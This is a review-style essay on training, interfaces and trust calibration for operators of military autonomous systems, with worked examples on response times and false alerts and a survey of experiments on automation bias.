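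In 2012 the Defense Science Board task force found that troops had often first learned to use autonomous systems in combat, because forces had rushed the equipment into service without time for exercises. No uncrewed autonomous system had completed formal operational testing before reaching the field. The Air Force took ten months to fully train a member of a Predator drone crew, while the Army took three months for the same position. Without a common test of crews' skills after training, it is hard to know whether the Army's training was too short or the Air Force's was longer than necessary.

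The task force recommended including autonomous systems in war games, military education and training before deploying them. It also wanted a single channel for operators in every service to report problems to designers. Operators had been using the equipment in ways its engineers never expected, so a course based only on the engineers' plans would have missed much of the operators' actual work.

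In 2016 the Defense Science Board recommended that people and machines train together across a wide range of missions and threats. Operators should learn what the machine can do and recognise when it is working outside its design assumptions. For an air-defence crew, that would mean exercises in which the software misidentifies some aircraft, so that the crew can practise spotting its mistakes.

Software that continues to learn after delivery is harder to train with, because the crew's knowledge of it can go out of date. The 2016 panel suggested giving operators a history of the system's training and experience, much as a colleague's rank and service record indicate what to expect. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because new training data could change a program's behaviour overnight, while an experienced sergeant is unlikely to change so quickly. The panel also suggested that crews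 and systems rehearse missions together, which would give the crew more current information if they did it after each significant change.

Puscas also calls for new courses on learning systems, so that operators can form an accurate mental model, a working idea of how the machine behaves. Cools and Maathuis cite a 2018 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, which argues that the better a learning weapon adapts to its surroundings, the harder its human teammates may find it to understand and use. If this is right, improving the machine could make the whole team perform worse until the crew adapts. The argument is theoretical and does not establish a fixed trade-off.

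Operators of uncrewed ships go through long periods when very little happens. Lynch and colleagues warn that a person watching a ship in open water may get bored and then need time to understand a sudden emergency. They recommend training for emergencies as well as normal operations. Krause expects operators to need extensive training and says armed forces will have to compete with private companies for people who are good at this work.

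### What the operator needs from the machine

The 2016 Defense Science Board panel wanted autonomous systems to be observable, predictable, directable and auditable. An observable system shows people relevant information about its state, and a predictable one gives them enough signs of what it will do next. People can correct or stop a directable system in time. An auditable system keeps an understandable record of its reasoning that nobody can alter.

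A drone searching for enemy radars shows how these properties differ. The drone is observable if a map shows its position and fuel level, and predictable if the map also shows where it will search next. The operator needs a command to remove a village from the search area. Investigators need a log of why the drone chose its target, but even an excellent log doesn't by itself give the operator a chance to prevent a mistake.

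The panel also wanted machines to monitor their own condition and detect when they are outside their operating limits. This should work well for a low battery or ice on a wing, but enemy deception is harder to detect. If false satellite signals put a drone's calculated position off by 20 kilometres, the drone may still report that everything is normal. Operators therefore need an independent check, such as a radar track from another aircraft.

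The 2012 task force wanted interfaces that make the basis of a system's decisions more apparent. Puscas sees some value in dashboards that show part of an AI system's reasoning, but warns that they add complexity and can weaken human control. An analyst with ten minutes could use a detailed account of why the software classified a vehicle as hostile, while an operator with ten seconds might be better off with one highlighted fact, such as that the tracked aircraft has been climbing like an airliner.

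Boulanin and colleagues rely less on the operator's reactions. They recommend combining three kinds of control:

- limits on the weapon itself, including its targets, tasks, duration and area;
- control of the environment, for instance by using the weapon only where no civilians are present;
- human-machine interaction, so that someone can supervise and intervene where necessary.

Limits on where and how long a weapon operates can make it easier to supervise. An operator has much less to watch for when a weapon searches an empty patch of sea for ten minutes than when it searches a busy harbour all day. Puscas regards the interface as a safeguard in case other controls fail or circumstances change unexpectedly. A force with an unreliable data link should set tighter limits before launch because it may be unable to correct the weapon afterwards.

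In the 2016 panel's diagram of human oversight, a person supervising "on the loop" can allow a system to act outside its designed constraints to take advantage of new opportunities. This is difficult to reconcile with the US directive, which ties a weapon's use to its design, testing and operator training. Such permission might be sensible for an unarmed survey drone, but with a weapon the operator would have to approve behaviour that nobody had tested, probably in a hurry.

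The reviewers also differ over how many machines one person can handle. The 2012 task force hoped that better autonomy would let one person operate several platforms for many missions and reduce staffing. Lynch and colleagues cite 2013 research that found existing interfaces were already poorly suited to monitoring a single vehicle. Both could be right, because the task force was describing what proper design might achieve. But a military should demonstrate the improvement before it cuts crews. The task force itself recommended using training to check whether the promised staff savings were real.

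### The dispute over levels of autonomy

In 2012 the Defense Science Board task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies that sorted systems into levels of autonomy and concluded that the studies did more harm than good. It urged the Pentagon to "abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy".

The task force's main objection was that a system can be at several levels of autonomy at once. A drone might navigate by itself, let its operator steer the camera, and need approval for each attack. Calling it "level 5" would hide who controls each function, which is what its crew most needs to understand. Levels also encourage designers to focus on making the computer more independent rather than on how well it and the operator work together, which is what matters.

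The task force proposed examining each design in three ways: how the work divides among people at different ranks, from the vehicle operator to the mission commander; how that division changes during a mission; and what the designers give up for each benefit. For example, software tuned for expected attacks may give more precise results but fail badly when something unexpected happens. If nobody considers this trade-off during design, the military may discover it later through higher training costs or accidents that investigators blame on "human error".

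Other reviews still use levels of autonomy. Lynch and colleagues adopt the International Maritime Organization's four degrees of ship autonomy and focus on the third, a remotely controlled ship with nobody aboard. Puscas lists understanding levels of autonomy as one of the challenges for training.

This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Lynch and her colleagues use the degrees mainly to say which ships they mean, while the task force objected to levels as a design tool. A label can be good enough for choosing which studies to read but useless for deciding what to put on a console. Lynch and her colleagues also acknowledge that a ship's autonomy can change during a voyage or differ between its systems.

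The alternative, a three-part analysis of tasks, timing and trade-offs, takes much longer to write and check than a reference to "degree three" in a contract or an international agreement. Five years after the task force proposed its framework, CNA still listed the lack of an agreed one among the main gaps in the field.

### More trust or better calibrated trust?

The 2012 Defense Science Board task force regarded lack of trust as an obstacle. It found that commanders and operators doubted whether autonomous functions would work as intended in every situation, and it recommended training techniques that "explicitly build trust". A second board panel changed the emphasis in 2016. It warned that people misapply autonomous systems when they trust them too much or too little, and called for an appropriate calibration of trust.

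The earlier advice made sense for some functions. The task force found that forces were underusing proven technology, such as automatic take-off and landing, and automatic return to base after a drone loses its link. If a function works reliably and operators refuse to use it, building their trust will also bring that trust closer to the function's actual reliability.

But the same task force described many autonomous designs as brittle and linked new kinds of failure to deaths from friendly fire. Trainers would therefore need to build operators' trust in automatic landing and, quite possibly, reduce their trust in target recognition.

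The task force also wanted testers to measure users' trust. These measurements would help only if testers compared them with the system's performance. A crew could report high trust because the system is excellent or only because they have never seen it fail.

The later reviews address both too little trust and too much. Krause describes trust within the armed forces as "underdeveloped" and recommends long-term engagement to close the gap, but he also quotes a senior US Navy commander who worries about trusting machines too much. Cools and Maathuis warn against both errors, but confusingly call both "automation bias".

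They also report a view of trust as a binary decision, which depends on whether people see an autonomous weapon as a tool or as a moral agent. This view is hard to reconcile with calibration, because an operator's trust should change with the conditions even if she still sees the weapon as a tool.

Boulanin and colleagues read the law of war as requiring the user to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them. A crew's confidence does not meet that requirement. If the commander can't predict the effects well enough, he or she should tighten the limits or not use the weapon.

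Calibrated trust is the better goal, but it is harder to achieve. In 2016 the Defense Science Board expected systems to support it "under defined conditions" in the near term. The board listed mutual predictability, in which people and machines can anticipate each other, among the capabilities that might arrive only in the long term. Battles rarely stay within defined conditions, so operators also need to know when those conditions no longer hold and their trust may be misplaced.

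### Which recommendations recur

The table summarises the main advice by theme. For the National Academies, it shows subjects on which the committee wanted more research.

| Review | Proficiency | Interaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, 2012 | Use autonomous systems in war games and pre-deployment training | Divide tasks explicitly between person and computer; show the basis of decisions | Build trust through training; measure it |
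| *Autonomous Horizons*, 2015 | Keep operators aware enough to take over | Share situation awareness; pass control back and forth | Match trust to the situation |
| Defense Science Board, 2016 | Train people and machines together; teach operating limits | Make systems observable, predictable, directable and auditable | Avoid too much and too little trust |
| Boulanin and colleagues, 2020 | Users must be able to limit the weapon's effects | Combine supervision with limits on targets, time and place | Require reasonable certainty about effects |
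| CNA, 2021 | Ask whether training and education are adequate | Ask how people and machines share work and authority | Ask whether testing is adequate |
| Krause, 2021 | Train extensively; recruit and keep skilled people | Make decision processes transparent | Close trust gaps through long-term engagement |
| National Academies, 2022 | Training for human-AI teams | Transparency and situation awareness | How trust develops in teams |
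| Puscas, 2022 | Develop new courses for systems that learn | Make interfaces usable; treat explanations with care | Calibrate trust and expectations |
| Lynch and colleagues, 2022 | Train for normal and emergency conditions | Design better alerts; support situation awareness | Consider trust together with transparency and accountability |
| Cools and Maathuis, 2024 | Use simulations, workshops and tabletop exercises | Make systems easier to understand | Avoid too much and too little trust |
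| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Build a shared understanding of tasks and roles | Improve explanations and the division of roles | Calibrate trust; create standard tests |

Training and understandable interfaces appear in nearly every row. Advice to calibrate trust is almost as common, especially after 2012. Other proposals are much rarer. The service record for learning software seems to be the 2016 panel's own idea, and the 2012 task force is unusual in recommending a single reporting channel for operators in every service. Neither proposal should be dismissed because few reviews make it. A reporting channel would be cheap and could reveal problems that none of the reviewers had thought of.

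### How independent the agreement is

Agreement among a dozen reviews is weaker evidence if they rely on the same people and papers. Endsley is the clearest example. She led *Autonomous Horizons* and chaired the National Academies committee. The Defense Science Board cited her work in 2016, Lynch and her colleagues also cite it, and Puscas interviewed her. When all of these reviewers recommend supporting the operator's situation awareness, they are partly repeating one researcher's advice.

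Another group of researchers, including Matthew Johnson and J. M. Bradshaw, helped shape the advice on interaction and trust. The 2016 panel cited their work for observability, predictability and directability, three of its four properties. Krause used an article by Bradshaw and others to explain how a machine's freedom can exceed its abilities, and Johnson was one of the experts Puscas interviewed.

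Some of the reviews overlap more directly. Puscas presents the three kinds of control from the SIPRI and ICRC project, so she did not arrive at them independently. Cools and Maathuis use a 2020 article by Warren and Hillas on trust in lethal autonomous weapons. Chen and colleagues also use it, but note that it lacks empirical validation.

The two reviews by Cools and Maathuis probably share a single literature search, so they should not count as independent surveys. *Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety of Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) reports starting with 10,354 studies, the same number as the 2024 paper. It lists four databases instead of five, and publication dates only from 2023 instead of 2013 to 2023. But it discusses articles from as early as 2013, so the narrower range may be a misprint. The 2025 paper does add recommendations, including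 fail-safe mechanisms, several layers of human oversight and international certification.

Shared sources can still be correct, and some of the agreement comes from reviews with different starting points. Boulanin and colleagues began with the law of war, ethics and military operations, while the 2012 task force began with obstacles to using drones and robots in the field. Both concluded that designers should pay more attention to what people do with the machine than to the machine's autonomy alone. Their agreement is stronger support for this conclusion than another literature review citing the same articles would be.

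The underlying research also has limits. Chen and her colleagues describe an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of which took place in laboratories. A principle that passes every laboratory test may still need adjustment for a tired crew on a moving ship. The recommendations the reviews share are worth testing, but agreement among reviewers can't replace the tests.

### Turning advice into a requirement

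Advice that an operator should be able to intervene in time needs numbers before anyone can test it. The following example uses invented figures. An operator has 12 seconds to stop an engagement. On average, the operator takes 3 seconds to notice a problem, 4 to understand it, 2 to decide and 1 to act, while the data link adds 1.5:

3 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 11.5 seconds

The design passes with half a second to spare if the designer checks only the averages. But people are not equally fast every time. Suppose that the time to notice has a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.5 seconds and the time to understand has one of 2 seconds. To keep the example simple, the other times do not vary. If the two varying times are independent, the standard deviation of the total is:

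√(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 seconds

The 12-second limit is (12 − 11.5) ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 standard deviations above the average. If the totals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 58% of attempts succeed and 42% come too late. For 95% to succeed, the operator would need 11.5 + (1.645 × 2.5) = 15.6 seconds.

A useful requirement would set a percentile, for example that operators must stop the engagement within 12 seconds in 95% of attempts. Designers could then compare ways to meet it. Suppose an alert that highlights doubtful tracks cuts the average time to notice to 1 second (standard deviation 0.5 seconds), while better training cuts the average time to understand to 3 seconds (standard deviation 1.2 seconds).

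| Design | Average total | Attempts that come too late | Time within which 95% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5 s | 42% | 15.6 s |
| New alert | 9.5 s | 11% | 12.9 s |
| Better training | 10.5 s | 22% | 13.7 s |
| Alert and training | 8.5 s | 0.4% | 10.6 s |

The design meets the requirement only with both changes. Improving the hardware elsewhere might not help as much, since 21% of attempts would still come too late even if engineers removed the entire link delay from the original design. The training standard could require operators to understand a highlighted problem within 5 seconds in 95% of trials, since 3 + (1.645 × 1.2) is just under 5.

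The requirement must also specify whether the success rate applies to each operator or to the whole force. A 95% success rate across the force could mean that one operator in 20 fails every time, so each certified operator should have to meet the standard. A certification test could identify a few operators who are nearly always slow, but if every operator is sometimes slow, the force needs a better display, better training or more time.

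These calculations may be too optimistic. A confusing track is likely to take longer both to notice and to understand, so long delays in the two steps would often occur together. In the extreme case where the delays always rise and fall together, their standard deviations add up to 3.5 seconds, and the original design needs 17.3 seconds for 95% of attempts to succeed. Very slow responses also tend to be more common in practice than a bell curve predicts. Testers should measure the whole sequence with realistic problems instead of adding up separate averages. If crews still can't meet the standard, the force could restrict the automatic mode to places where a mistaken engagement is much less likely.

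## Theories of skill, supervision and trust

Much of the reviewers' advice comes from theories that psychologists and engineers first developed for chemical plants, power stations and airliners. The theories offer possible explanations for why a trained operator with a working display may still fail to stop a wrong engagement. They also predict which remedies should help, including some less obvious than the usual ones of more training and better screens.

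### How automation takes away practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes a designer who considers people unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The designer also makes mistakes, and the operator still has to do the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation is hard because physical skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice keeps overshooting. An operator who has only watched the automation for a long time may have become a novice again. They would then struggle to tell whether an odd reading means the plant is faulty or their last correction was clumsy. Operators mostly have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill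 than usual.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge argues that people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so they forget much of what they only hear in a classroom. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. An air-defence force could face this problem once the last people who classified radar tracks by hand retire.

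Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the situation. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a missile crew with ten seconds to intervene has no time to build up that picture.

She recommends that operators control the system manually for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. They can learn the system's basic behaviour on a crude simulator, but need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, so operators should practise general problem-solving as well as set responses. The most successful automated systems may therefore require the most spending on training, because operators rarely need to intervene. The 2012 Defense Science Board task force hoped that better autonomy would reduce staffing, but some of the savings might have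 to be spent on keeping the remaining operators in practice.

The argument applies only to tasks a person could still do. Nobody can steer an interceptor into a supersonic missile by hand, so practising that would be pointless. The crew should practise recognising a doubtful track, cancelling an engagement and changing mode. Bainbridge accepts that failures lasting only seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the system.

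Her paper briefly reviews other people's research, none of it on weapons. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) later used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to identify where the ironies persist. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the usual remedies of training, procedures and automation treat variation in human performance as a problem to control, although few of them would work if people didn't adapt. If that is right, a certification test should include some unscripted faults and judge crews on the outcome, because a strict checklist would fail an operator who found a better solution.

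### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge thinks it is humanly impossible to monitor an automated system just by watching it. She cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can copy figures without noticing what they are.

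A second difficulty is that if a force uses software because it classifies tracks faster and better than people do, the operator can't verify its work by repeating the calculation. At most, the operator can judge whether the answer seems acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", which is probably too strong for air defence. The operator there may have information the software lacks, such as a call from air traffic control about an airliner that has left its route, and the operator's check is most useful when it draws on such separate information.

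Endsley's theory of situation awareness helps explain what a passive monitor loses. A fully aware operator might perceive a track's height and speed, understand that it is an airliner climbing away from an airport, and anticipate that it will soon turn onto its usual route. If the display shows only the label "hostile", the operator gets a classification without any of this awareness.

She argues that the more reliable automation becomes, the less its operators know about the situation and the less able they are to take over. One cause is that operators stop monitoring the machine effectively after it has worked well for a long time, as Bainbridge also observed.

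In a hypothetical example, an early system makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and its operator catches 80% of them, so 2 get through. An improved version makes only 2 errors, but the operator has almost stopped checking and catches 20%, so 1.6 get through. The machine's error rate has fallen by 80%, but the team's has fallen by only 20%. The upgrade still helped, but the force should measure the operator's catch rate again after it.

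Automation can also free people to think. Bainbridge cites research in which pilots using an autopilot planned ahead more when their aircraft had an emergency, but less in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was already handling those conditions. The effect on awareness therefore seems to depend on which part of the work the machine takes over.

She therefore advises that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can recover. She opposes adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. Deliberate misclassifications are better kept for simulators and exercises. She also wonders whether operators might learn less from a very clear display, because they no longer have to think about what it shows.

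### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can do into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. Rating each stage separately partly addresses the Defense Science Board's complaint that a single level of autonomy hides who controls each function.

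A missile battery shows why the stages matter. Its radar finds the tracks, its software classifies them, and the launcher fires and guides the interceptor. Switching from operator approval to automatic mode may change only the third stage, the choice of target. In both modes the operator depends on the software's analysis, so a person who approves every shot can still fire on an airliner because the software has labelled it a missile.

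Under the model, designers evaluate a design mainly by its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. They must also consider how reliable the automation is and what happens if it is wrong. These criteria can conflict. For example, automating the analysis may relieve an overloaded operator but also remove the practice they need to spot a bad classification. The four stages don't specify how to weigh one criterion against another.

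Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex systems, agree with Kaber that models dividing automation into stages may not describe operators' behaviour outside simple, artificial tasks, so they may not predict what a crew will do. The stages are still useful for writing a requirement, because using them means stating who does what, but only a trial with a real crew can show whether that division works.

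### What operators base their trust on

No operator fully understands a complex weapon or can foresee every situation in which it will be used. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when full understanding is impractical. They base this trust on performance, process and purpose. An operator may trust an air-defence system because it has classified tracks correctly before (performance), because its method seems suited to the situation (process), or because its designers built it for this kind of defence (purpose).

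These can conflict. A system with an excellent record against aircraft may use a method that works poorly against small drones, and a crew that relies on the record will trust the system too much against drones. An example in Wood (2026), *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, illustrates the role of purpose. A peacekeeping force might distrust a highly lethal attack drone that a regular army unit trusts, because the drone suits the army unit's mission but not the peacekeepers'.

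Lee and See call inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the rejection of useful automation "disuse". They acknowledge that reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, an operator might accept the software's tracking but check its classifications and refuse to use its automatic mode.

Their theory adds resolution and specificity to calibration. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular component or time. An operator who trusts the whole console "fairly well" has neither, even if that level of trust matches the console's average performance.

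All three depend on someone knowing how good the system is, and peacetime tests can supply a figure only for familiar aircraft and jamming.

### A worked example with 1,000 tracks

An operator could easily misjudge a good system. In a hypothetical example, a system follows 1,000 tracks, of which 20 are hostile. It flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the others, which produces 19 correct alerts and 49 false ones. Only 28% of the alerts are correct, although the system classifies 95% of all tracks correctly.

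The operator can check alerts against other information, such as flight plans. This removes 90% of the false alerts but also 10% of the correct ones, leaving about 5 false and 17 correct alerts. If each check takes 30 seconds, checking all 68 alerts takes 34 minutes. An operator with 17 minutes can check only half of them, and the result then depends on how the unchecked alerts are handled.

| Procedure | Non-hostile tracks attacked | Hostile tracks attacked | Hostile tracks missed |
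|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 49 | 19 | 1 |
| All alerts checked | 5 | 17 | 3 |
| Half checked, the rest go ahead | 27 | 18 | 2 |
| Half checked, the rest wait | 2 | 9 | 11 |

In the third row, the weapon fires unless the operator objects, or the operator approves the remaining alerts without checking them. In the fourth, the weapon fires only after the operator finishes a check, which protects airliners but misses more than half of the hostile tracks. A force has to decide which mistake is worse before choosing what the system does when time runs out.

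A display that put the most doubtful alerts first could help, but even if it ranked them perfectly and the operator spent all 34 checks on false alerts, about 18 false alerts would still go ahead. A display that cut each check to 15 seconds without making it less accurate would help more, because the operator could then check all 68 alerts.

Training can distort trust if exercises contain too many hostile tracks. When half of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, the same system produces 475 correct alerts and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alerts are correct. A crew that trains only on raids like this will trust alerts far too much on an ordinary watch, when few tracks are hostile. It needs long sessions with few hostile tracks as well as raids in which it can practise responding to attacks.

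The right level of trust also differs between outputs. Of the 932 tracks that the system doesn't flag, 931 are harmless, so the absence of an alert deserves much more trust than an alert. If only 2 in 1,000 tracks were hostile, fewer than 4% of alerts would be correct, even though the system was the same. Crews therefore need to know roughly how many hostile tracks to expect, as well as the system's error rates.

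All of this assumes that the operator's check is independent of the software's. If the operator looks at the same misleading radar data as the software, both may make the same mistake, and the check will remove far fewer than 90% of the false alerts.

### Tools and teammates

The traditional view is that the operator supervises a tool. This view keeps responsibility with people and leads to requirements that engineers can test, such as a stop control, a maximum response time and a limit on the number of machines per operator. The main objection is that the supervisor may have the impossible monitoring task described above. Wood also considers it risky to treat an opaque and potentially unpredictable system as something one simply uses, like a hammer.

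Others see the operator and machine as teammates, an idea that *Autonomous Horizons* promoted in 2015. The best argument for it is that people who share work need to know who is doing what. Bainbridge warned that unclear responsibilities cause the same problems between people and computers as within human teams. She cited one study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

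The comparison is weaker for understanding. A colleague can realise that someone has misunderstood the plan, but it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to share an understanding of it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side. They also imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its programming, which soldiers could easily mistake for loyalty.

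A requirement based on teamwork would make the display show whether the crew or the machine has each task and announce every handover. Testers would score the crew and machine together. Both are good ideas even if the operator thinks of the machine as a tool.

### Five levels of human control

Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, grades the relationship by how much a person decides. He wrote the guidelines as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. His levels are:

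1. a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack;
2. software lists targets and a person chooses among them;
3. software selects a target and a person must approve the attack;
4. software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack;
5. software selects and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey considers the first level ideal and the second acceptable if the person actually deliberates. He rejects the other three. He bases this on the difference between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. Under pressure, people tend to settle on one interpretation and ignore what they can't see. For example, an operator may mistake a man firing a rifle for a fighter because they haven't looked around and noticed the wolf hunting his goats. Even at the second level, operators may simply choose the top target if the software ranks the list.

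The 1,000-track example supports part of his case. When time is short, a veto leads to the result in the third row of the table. Requiring approval leads to the result in the fourth row if the operator holds back unchecked alerts, but it is no better than a veto if the operator approves them unread.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, also written for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini object to applying one standard everywhere because it could ban established defences against rockets and shells, such as Israel's Iron Dome. They would make the first two levels the default and have states agree on exceptions. Approval could be enough for targets that people had selected during planning, or in deserts and on the high seas where no civilians are present. A veto could be enough for defending occupied sites and vehicles. They would never allow the fifth level and would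 push for more control over weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms.

This is more practical than a uniform rule, but like the US exemption for local defence, it relies on a person who may have no time to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft as an example of automation bias. A requirement based on their rules would set a level of control and a minimum time to deliberate for each mission and location. A crew that moved its battery closer to an airline route might therefore have to change modes.

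### Handlers and trained animals

Wood compares the operator of an opaque AI system to the handler of a military dog. Handlers can't see how a dog reaches its decisions, but they work with it long enough to sense when it may misbehave. He argues that familiarity matters more than transparency, and that future operators should be present while engineers train the system, see its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler decides whether it is safe to let the system act and is responsible for the result. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find out what went wrong.

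This model is attractive because it provides the practice and feedback that supervisors of automation usually lack. It also lets operators experience failures, which a polished demonstration would hide.

Wood acknowledges several differences between dogs and machines. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, and bad training data or electronic attack can cause failures unlike those of a frightened animal. Soldiers may also become too attached to a machine. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. As a solution, he suggests pairing the handler with the software, which would be installed in a replaceable vehicle before deployment.

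The harder problem is whether a handler's feel for the machine is accurate. Wood values well-trained "gut feelings" because there may be no time to study an explanation, but Sharkey regards quick, automatic judgments as a main source of targeting errors. Gut feelings are most likely to be useful when the handler has seen many similar cases and learned the outcome of each, and are least useful against a new decoy or after a software update. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe definitions of trust that begin with an accurate mental model, which lets the operator predict what the system will do. On that view, familiarity helps only as far as it improves the operator's mental model.

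Testers could check this directly by showing handlers new situations and asking them to predict where the system would fail. A requirement could include a minimum score and a retest after each significant update. Wood's condition that handlers attend the system's training would be harder to meet, since thousands of operators may use the same software. A force might have to send a few operators to the training and have them teach the others.

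### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They start from mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Their strongest argument is that continuous control depends on a link that an enemy can jam. Constant supervision may also slow a system whose main advantage is speed, and armed forces already assign responsibility through the chain of command.

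In their fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes it offers, tells it to prioritize concealment over speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle can't get a message through, so it takes the detour and receives approval partway along.

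It is a sensible decision for an ambulance, but the same freedom in a weapon could be disastrous, and the US directive would require a weapon to stop if it reached its limits without a link. The story is also limited as evidence because Hepworth and colleagues chose its ending. They use it, along with recent research, to revise a 2020 assessment by R. J. Bunker, who gave mixed answers on whether machines could share understanding, follow a commander's intent, carry out mission orders and show disciplined initiative. They change all four answers to yes, some with qualifications. They agree with Bunker that mutual trust does not apply, because the machine cannot trust the commander.

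Their model would still improve a requirement. The machine would have to repeat the order in its own terms before setting off, so that the commander could catch a misunderstanding. Each limit would need a number and an instruction for what to do if the link fails, and testers could check that the machine follows the instruction by cutting the link during a trial. Much of the training would also shift from the operator to the commander, whose certification the US directive does not require.

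## Experiments and surveys on operators' trust and performance

Bainbridge and Endsley expected people to check a machine less as it proves more reliable. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), supports this expectation. It reports that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

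There is much less research on military tasks, and the results are mixed. Students choosing missiles did worse when software recommended the wrong one. Israeli military personnel, however, were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human officers than from software. AI labels had no detectable effect on Australian cadets.

### Choosing a Tomahawk missile

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike, and wanted some to circle until a target appeared. If an enemy air-defence launcher switched on its radar, the operator would have to find a missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, then decide whether that missile's original target could wait.

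In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend a missile. They recruited 64 University of Virginia undergraduates, who trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. Each student made two decisions using a printed table of missiles and targets. For one decision, shaded circles showed the software's rating of each candidate, and for the other the student had only the data. Half the students also received intelligence that the software couldn't take into account and that made its top recommendation wrong.

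The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations (p < 0.001, where p is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the aid had no effect). The aid made no significant difference to overall accuracy (p = 0.222), but students with a wrong recommendation were less accurate than those with a correct one (p = 0.024). They also decided just as quickly, so they apparently didn't slow down to resolve the conflict between the recommendation and the intelligence.

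This looks like automation bias, but the intelligence alone may have made the problem harder. A better experiment would have given the same intelligence to students without the aid. The statistical test is also meant for paired answers from the same people, but different students received the correct and incorrect recommendations. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect.

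A 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder compared pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft with and without computer advice. Pilots given accurate advice did better than those given none, but pilots given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display information rather than recommend an action.

An aid does not have to be perfectly reliable to improve operators' accuracy. Suppose operators make the right choice 80% of the time unaided, 95% of the time with correct advice and 40% of the time with wrong advice. The aid improves accuracy overall if its advice is correct more than (80 − 40) ÷ (95 − 40) ≈ 73% of the time. An aid that is right 90% of the time would therefore help on average, even though its wrong advice halves operators' accuracy. A force might still reject it if the mistakes it causes, such as hitting a hospital,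 are much worse than the ones it prevents, such as missing a launcher.

Cummings and Guerlain chose a compromise for their next prototype. Software would find every missile that could reach the new target, but would not recommend one until further tests had shown how operators made the choice. In the four-stage model, this automates the analysis and leaves the decision to a person. The experiment used a paper mock-up of a system that had no trained operators yet, so its results are weak evidence about today's Tomahawk crews.

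### Knowledge of AI and willingness to follow it

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They took part as members of the general public, not as military operators.

The participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds, each with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The instructions described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct.

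Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who knew a little about AI would be the most likely to rely on it. They measured each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it, then combined the scores. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. The peak was largest for familiarity alone, where the chance rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

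If this pattern holds for operators, a short introduction to AI could make them rely on it more without teaching them when to doubt it. But the curve shows how often people switched, whether the correction they accepted was good or bad, so it does not show how often switching was a mistake. The top of the curve may also depend on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

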